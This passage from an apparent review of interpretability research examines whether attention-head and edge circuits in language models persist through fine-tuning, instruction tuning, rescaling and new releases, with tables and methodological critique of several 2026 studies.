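If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 100, 60 and 20 of them change over three steps, the change rate is the average of 10%, 6% and 2%, or 6%. On three of the tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Most added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The pattern was similar with LoRA, two other methods that train few parameters, and full fine-tuning. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest change rates.

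Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components, but part of the difference between node change and edge change comes from how they measure it. A head counts as unchanged if the circuit keeps at least one of its edges, so replacing 15 of a head's 20 selected edges counts as a large change in edges but no change in nodes. They also measured how much circuits vary when the prompts change, but did not subtract this variation from the change between checkpoints.

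One test suggests that the edge changes are not just noise. The researchers gave more trainable parameters to the five layers where edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, accuracy reached 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when they chose five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2 and 81.7 per cent. The changed edges helped to identify layers where training was useful, but this doesn't confirm that each new edge belongs to the mechanism.

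The two fine-tuning studies are compatible because Prakash and colleagues tested whether old heads still worked and what they did, while Wang and colleagues searched for new circuits and compared their parts. The arithmetic circuits from before and after fine-tuning also explain different behaviour. Faithfulness was above 80 per cent at almost every checkpoint, but before fine-tuning, a faithful circuit reproduced the output of a model that was usually wrong. The new edges may have appeared because the model learned a new method rather than changed an old one.

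Larger changes can occur even when a model isn't learning a difficult new task. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compared the top 300 edges for bias in favour of one's own group and against outsiders. After one kind of fine-tuning, a Llama-3 model's circuit for the favoured group shared no edges with the original, while the circuit for both groups together kept 84 per cent. An unstable search may partly explain such an extreme contrast. The training method may also matter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of teaching science questions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and concluded that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than training on example answers.

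### Base and instruct versions

Instruction tuning is the update that matters most to users of open models, because many circuit studies use base models and most applications use instruct models. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the base and instruct versions of three models on prompts that contradict a known fact. For example, a prompt might state that Lionel Messi plays basketball and then ask the model to complete "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The researchers scored every attention head by how strongly its output pushed the model towards the false answer or the one learned in training.

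The instruct versions accepted the false statement much less often, but most of the important heads were the same.

| Model | Follows the false statement: base → instruct | Overlap of top heads | Overlap of top 50 edges | Drop after suppressing five heads: base, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 31 points, 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 41 points, 12 points |
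| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 | 83 points, 34 points |

The last column shows the effect of suppressing the five heads that most favour the false statement. The drop is much smaller in the instruct versions, which started from lower rates. As a share of the starting rate, it was 46 per cent in the base Llama and 38 per cent in the instruct version, and 95 and 92 per cent in the two Gemma models. Suppressing random heads from similar layers had almost no effect. The main heads were in the later part of the network, with the middle head of the ranking at more than 75 per cent of depth in every version.

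Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes how strongly existing heads act without replacing the circuit, and that tools built on a base model should transfer directly to its instruct version. The first conclusion is fairly well supported for heads but less so for connections, where the overlap between the base and instruct versions depends on the cut-off. In Qwen2.5-3B, the overlap was 0.67 for the top ten connections and 0.35 for the top 1,000. They compared these overlaps with chance but not with the overlap between repeated searches of one version. They left direct patching between versions to future work, so the claim about tools is still a prediction.

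Neurons seem to change more than heads. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared circuits of 200 neurons in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. The circuits in the two versions of each model had only 17 to 58 neurons in common, depending on the task, with 17 and 28 for refusal. They were concentrated in similar layers, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the neurons. But neuron circuits also differ greatly between examples in a single model, so these figures alone don't show how much of the change came from training.

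### Moving a circuit between versions

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran the test that an overlap score cannot replace. They studied anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low or a high number, followed by a factual question with nine possible answers. In the matched control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number. The researchers used 100 questions with the options in four different orders, and measured

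m = score of the correct answer − score of the answer that matches the irrelevant number.

They ranked edges with EAP-IG. The base and instruct versions shared 64 to 66 per cent of the top 5 per cent of edges. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared 66 to 71 per cent, so instruction tuning changed the list of edges only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. The broad layer pattern also stayed the same within each family, with the Qwen edges starting mostly in the middle and late layers and the Llama edges earlier.

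To test a circuit, the researchers kept its edges at their values from the control prompt and set all other edges to their values from the prompt with the number. Averaged over all circuit sizes, the faithfulness of circuits from the other version was 0.90 to 0.99, about the same as that of a model's own circuits (0.92 to 0.97). Random edge sets scored 0.25 to 0.33.

These averages are a poor guide to small circuits, because sizes up to 5 per cent make up only a twentieth of the range. The random score is also less meaningful than it looks, because the largest partial circuit contained half the edges and scores between there and the full model were filled in with a straight line. A set that recovered nothing with half the edges would still have scored 0.25.

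At 5 per cent of the edges, the results varied much more. The table shows the results of running the base model's circuit in the instruct version, as someone with an existing map of a base model would want to do.

| Instruct model | Irrelevant number | Its own circuit | The base model's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | high | 1.07 | 0.88 |
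| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | high | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Random sets scored about 0, so the base model's circuit was useful in most of the four cases, but it worked well in only one. A score of 1.86 is not a success, because the circuit overshot the full model by almost as much as an empty circuit would undershoot it. Transfer from instruct to base was also uneven. In the base Qwen model, faithfulness for low numbers was 0.92 with the model's own circuit and 0.29 with the instruct version's.

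Some of this unevenness probably comes from the search or the measure. The instruct model's circuit for high numbers scored 0.78 when the researchers tested it on low numbers in the base Qwen model. It did much better than the circuit that differed only in version, even though it differed in both version and number. Even so, anyone who relies on a small set of edges needs to test that particular set. Owusu and colleagues likewise advise that interventions may need rechecking after post-training.

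### Checking an old circuit after an update

The test that Prakash and colleagues used is fast enough to run after every update. With 500 prompts, it takes 500 runs of the full model, 500 of the old circuit and 5,000 for ten random circuits of the same size. At the 50 short prompts a second assumed earlier, these runs take two minutes. Finding the average head outputs adds a few seconds. The first of the four rounds in their original search tested 1,024 heads on 300 prompts, which would take about 1.7 hours at the same speed.

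The prompts should match the way people will use the new version. Pandere and colleagues gave both versions identical plain text, without the special markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. This makes the comparison fair, but an instruct model may behave differently in a real conversation, so an old circuit could pass a test on plain text and fail with the chat markers included.

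A sufficiency test needs to be paired with a necessity test, because training can leave a mechanism intact but stop the model from relying on it. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left an ability from pretraining in place but made the model bypass it. The old circuit might still work alone in such a model, but removing it would have little effect on normal answers. Removing the circuit, and ten random sets of components for comparison, takes less than a minute on 200 prompts.

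A new gradient search is worth running even if the old circuit passes. EAP-IG with five steps on 1,000 prompt pairs takes about as much computation as 17,000 forward passes, or roughly six minutes. The new circuit shows how faithful a circuit of the same size as the old one can be. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the base model's circuit scored a poor 0.17 for low numbers, but the model's own circuit scored only 0.41, so 5 per cent of the edges was too few for either. The new search can also find additions, such as the extra heads in Goat, that a test of the old circuit would miss.

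If the old circuit does nearly as well as the new one, its labels are a reasonable starting point and may save the researcher hours of reading. The labels still need to be checked with a few swaps between prompts, since a head can stay important while its function changes. Claims about individual edges or neurons need the most caution and should still be compared with the overlap between repeated searches of a single version.

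## Do circuits carry over to new releases, other sizes and other families?

Head numbers carry over from a model to its fine-tuned versions, but not to a model trained from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so head 17 of layer 17 need not have the same function in two runs. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. A model of another size may not have a layer 17.

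Researchers therefore have to match circuits by what their parts do, by relative depth, or with a mapping learned from data. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement, avoids this problem by comparing languages within each model instead of comparing head numbers between models.

### Training the same model twice

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured how much attention heads differ when only the random starting point changes. They trained each small model (2, 4 or 8 layers) 50 times, and a model the size of GPT-2 small five times. They compared each head's attention weights on 100 prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another copy of the model, and kept the best match.

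Early and late layers matched well, but middle layers did not. In one 8-layer design, the average cosine similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers diverged more in deeper models, and in all models when prompts were longer. The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads.

This is discouraging for anyone looking for circuits at mid-depth, but the largest model had only 124 million parameters, and training with AdamW, an optimiser that most developers of large models use, made the heads considerably more stable. The measure also covers only where a head attends, not what it writes, so a poor match does not show that the algorithm is different.

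Some heads are easy to match between models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few "universal heads" that sit in similar positions, typically in the first or second layer, in several Llama models and two Qwen models. Removing them damages performance on all kinds of task, so finding them does little to explain any particular behaviour.

### One algorithm, different heads

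Matching by function means running the same experiments in each model and comparing the results. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) did this for three models from different developers, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. Each model saw a few sentences with invented labels, "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and then had to label a new sentence.

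In their account, heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at the position of that sentence's label. Later "reader" heads compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching label. Another group of heads, the "brakes", makes the most recent label less likely to be predicted.

To test the reader heads, Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence in the prompt with one of the opposite class but kept the original label. This made the right answer less likely. They then reran the original prompt, replacing only the outputs of 20 reader heads with those from the altered prompt. The table gives the change, in nats, in the right answer's log-probability relative to the wrong answer's, for one type of label.

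| Model | Layers containing readers | Whole prompt altered | Only 20 reader heads altered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21–29 of 36 | −1.80 | −1.08 | 60% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 21–29 of 36 | −2.05 | −2.16 | 105% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14–27 of 28 | −1.92 | −0.86 | 45% |

Sixteen random heads produced a change of only −0.11 in SmolLM3 and −0.16 in Llama. The readers therefore matter in all three models, but they are in different places and pass on their results differently. Part of the signal goes through attention heads in the last six layers in Qwen and SmolLM3, but blocking the equivalent route in Llama made no difference.

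A search for single important heads can miss a match, as the brakes show. Gao and Gao removed each head they tested in Llama's later layers individually, and none changed the score by more than 0.12 nats. Removing 24 suspected brakes together changed it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

This is good evidence for a shared algorithm, though the standard for a match was fairly loose. An effect counted as replicated if it had the same sign, was clearly different from zero and exceeded its control. Effect sizes differed by up to a factor of three. Gao and Gao point out that the architecture guarantees some of the similarities, since, for example, a model can only find a class stored at a label by attending to that label. Their summary lists 13 links in the mechanism and marks six as not tested in Llama.

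A researcher who knows the algorithm in one model can reuse the prompts and the hypothesis in the next, but still has to search for the components that carry it out. Gao and Gao had to find the readers and brakes again in each model.

### Predicting a circuit with a learned mapping

Shao and colleagues try to avoid the second search. Their method, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), uses the importance scores of components in a small source model to predict which components matter in a larger target model.

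The source scores form a list s, with one number per head or MLP block. An alignment matrix W converts them into scores for the target's components:

ŝ = sW.

Llama-3.2-1B has 528 components and Llama-3.2-3B has 700, so W contains 369,600 numbers. The method then turns each predicted score into a value between 0 and 1:

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŝ)).

These values form a soft mask. Instead of keeping or removing a component outright, the method blends its values from the clean and corrupted prompts:

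new activation = m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation.

For example, if one source component has a score of 2, all others have 0, and its weights in W for two target components are 1.5 and −1, the targets' predicted scores are 3 and −2. Their mask values are then about 0.95 and 0.12, so the first target stays close to its clean activation and the second is close to its corrupted one.

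Training adjusts W to minimise

loss = KL(clean output ‖ output with the mask) + λ × (average of m).

The first term is small when the masked model behaves like the full one on the clean prompt. The second penalises keeping too many components, since a mask of all ones would match the full model perfectly without showing which components matter. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training does not need a known circuit in the target model.

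### Results from 1 to 3 billion parameters

Shao and colleagues used the same six tasks as Li and Subramani. They measured the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model. Higher scores are better. In the main test, they trained W on five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. "Direct attribution" means scoring the 3-billion-parameter model's own components with integrated gradients.

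| Task | Random mapping | Direct attribution | DFA, task held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice (colours) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| ARC, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

DFA's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic, where direct attribution did no better than a random mapping. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and DFA 0.41. DFA's arithmetic scores of about 0.5 show that it found useful components, but not that it would beat a direct search that worked.

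Holding out a task is also a weaker test when the training tasks include similar ones. When the test task was addition, the training tasks included subtraction, and when it was the easy ARC questions, they included the hard ones. The colour questions are multiple-choice, like ARC. DFA scored 0.31 on IOI, the only task without a close relative.

The control experiments partly support the learned mapping. Shuffling the source scores before applying W lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30. A fixed mapping based only on relative depth and component type scored 0.25 on every task, so a circuit's rough location in a small model is not enough to identify its components in a larger one. None of the controls applied W to source scores from a different task, which would have shown whether the mapping predicts a circuit for each task or a set of components useful for most of them.

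Shao and colleagues tried a more flexible mapping, replacing W with a small neural network. This raised the average to 0.50 when they trained and tested on the same task, but it scored only 0.32 on held-out tasks. The extra flexibility probably helped it learn a good mask for the training tasks rather than a general correspondence between the models.

### Larger gaps and a second family

The next table gives averages for all six pairs of models. Those for Qwen-2.5 leave out addition.

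| Source → target | Direct attribution | DFA, task held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

DFA's score was about the same for the 8-billion-parameter target as for the 3-billion one, but direct attribution worked much better in the larger model. Transfer therefore weakened relative to direct attribution, which only partly supports Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. The 3B → 8B pair also counts against that conclusion, because it has a smaller gap than 1B → 8B but a lower score.

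The results for Qwen-2.5 are close to the random level of about 0.25. In some tests, the source scores seemed to make the results worse. With another attribution method, on the colour questions for the 0.5B → 3B pair, shuffled source scores gave 0.60 and the real ones gave 0.34.

The Llama models' common origin may partly explain their better results. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and training what was left. If this is why DFA works better for Llama, it would be less useful for separately trained models.

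### What the mapping costs

DFA still has to run the target model many times. Shao and colleagues give no GPU-hours and say that the saving comes from reusing the mapping, W, for new tasks. For held-out tests, they trained W on 30,880 to 65,170 prompt pairs. If each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, going through the data once takes as much computation as about 124,000 to 261,000 forward passes, compared with about 17,000 for a direct search with EAP-IG. W would therefore have to replace roughly 7 to 15 direct searches before it reduced total computation, and each new task also needs a search in the source model.

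Even then, predicting the scores would save time only on the search, not on the labelling, which takes much longer. The predicted score for each head in the target model is a weighted sum of the scores of all the heads in the small model, so a high score doesn't mean that the head does the same job as any head in the small model.

### Refusal heads in larger models

Besides the three models he analysed in depth, Frank looked for refusal heads in nine others with 3 to 72 billion parameters. He ran the same tests on these nine except the knockout, so the results can suggest candidates but cannot show that two models have the same circuit.

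Every model had a head with a measurable effect. Swapping the best candidate's activation closed 1.0 to 4.7 per cent of the gap between sensitive and control prompts. Four pairs of models from the same generation can be compared by size. The table shows the effect of the strongest head in the directional test, in nats per token, and the depth of the best candidate in the interchange test.

| Pair | Effect: smaller → larger model | Depth: smaller → larger model |
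|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 50% → 90% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 41% → 95% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 47% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 89% → 99% |

(Frank gives 79 per cent for the larger Phi-4, but layer 38 of its 40 layers is at 95 per cent.)

The strongest single head had less effect in the larger model of every pair, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 and 57 in Qwen2.5. This would make sense if the computation is spread over more heads in larger models. But not all the interchange results follow this pattern. In Qwen3, the best candidate's necessity rose from 1.1 per cent in the smaller model to 3.2 per cent in the larger one.

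The depths fit poorly with the idea that refusal starts at mid-depth. In seven of the nine additional models, the best candidate was at 88 per cent of depth or later. Only GLM-Z1-9B (48 per cent) and Llama-3.3-70B (33 per cent) had their best candidate at mid-depth.

The method may be responsible. The first screen, direct logit attribution, had also ranked Qwen3-8B's mid-depth gate very low. In Llama-3.3-70B, it picked out a head in layer 77 of 80, with a necessity of 1.3 per cent. Frank found the mid-depth head, whose necessity was 2.0 per cent, only with a different screen that compared ordinary prompts with prompts in a substitution cipher. The best candidate in the small Llama model also changed with the number of prompts, from a head in layer 13 with 16 prompt pairs to one in layer 27, the last layer, with 120.

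### A 70-billion-parameter circuit with no smaller counterpart

A circuit can't carry over from a small model that lacks the behaviour. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, reports this problem. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter on 68 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions, while the 7-billion version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did slightly better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters.

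The researchers calculated every component's direct contribution to the correct answer's letter on 128 prompts, then patched only the most promising components. Just 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions. Patching these 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The correct letter head with the largest direct contribution was in layer 40 of 80.

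Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the heads picked out "the Nth item in a list", and reduced the relevant part of their queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, this reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The study shows that patching works in a very large model, but it mapped mainly the last steps of the circuit and did not test whether other models have them. Much smaller models can now answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers could look for similar heads in them.

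### Moving a direction between models

Some researchers want to transfer a direction in the residual stream instead of a list of heads. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) took the direction that marks politically sensitive prompts in Qwen3-8B and removed it from the activations of GLM-4-9B, which have the same number of dimensions. GLM refused five of 48 prompts before the change and four afterwards. By contrast, removing a model's own direction eliminated refusals in every model he tested.

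The cosine similarity between the Qwen direction and GLM's own was 0.004. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so these two were effectively unrelated. This would be expected even if both models used the same algorithm, because separate training runs represent the same concepts along different directions. A fairer test would first fit a mapping between the two residual streams on ordinary text, then apply that mapping to the direction. The experiment also started with only five refusals, too few to detect a small effect.

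### Successive releases of one family

Few studies directly compare circuits across successive releases, and there seems to be no published test of a Qwen2.5 circuit in Qwen3 or of a Llama 3 circuit in Llama 3.1. The closest is an exploratory screen in which Frank ran 24 political prompts through four Qwen models.

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% |
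| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% |

The newer models had stopped refusing, but their answers followed the Chinese government's line more closely. An automated judge scored this from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.62 in Qwen2.5 to 5.0 in Qwen3.5. The top head's direct contribution to refusal was largest in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Because the newer models had stopped refusing, the drop doesn't show whether the old mechanism disappeared or now produces slanted answers instead. Frank advises against assuming that heads stay in the same place from one generation to the next.

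The architecture also changes between releases. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of technical reports on open models, Qwen3's developers removed the constant terms that Qwen2 added to queries, keys and values. They also added QK-norm, which rescales each query and key before the model compares them. With QK-norm, an attention score is no longer a simple product of two residual stream vectors and a fixed matrix, so methods that split the score into pairs of features have to treat the rescaling as fixed. Qwen3.5's switch to Gated DeltaNet in most layers was a bigger change, and the best block of layers to repeat also moved.

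Researchers can't tell from a version number whether the developer trained a new release from scratch, but if it has the same shape as the old one, they can compare the two models' weights layer by layer. If the weights are very similar, one model probably continues from the other or both share a recent ancestor, so the head numbers still correspond and the old circuit is worth testing directly. If the weights are unrelated, the prompts, controls and hypothesis are still useful, but researchers must score and label the components again.
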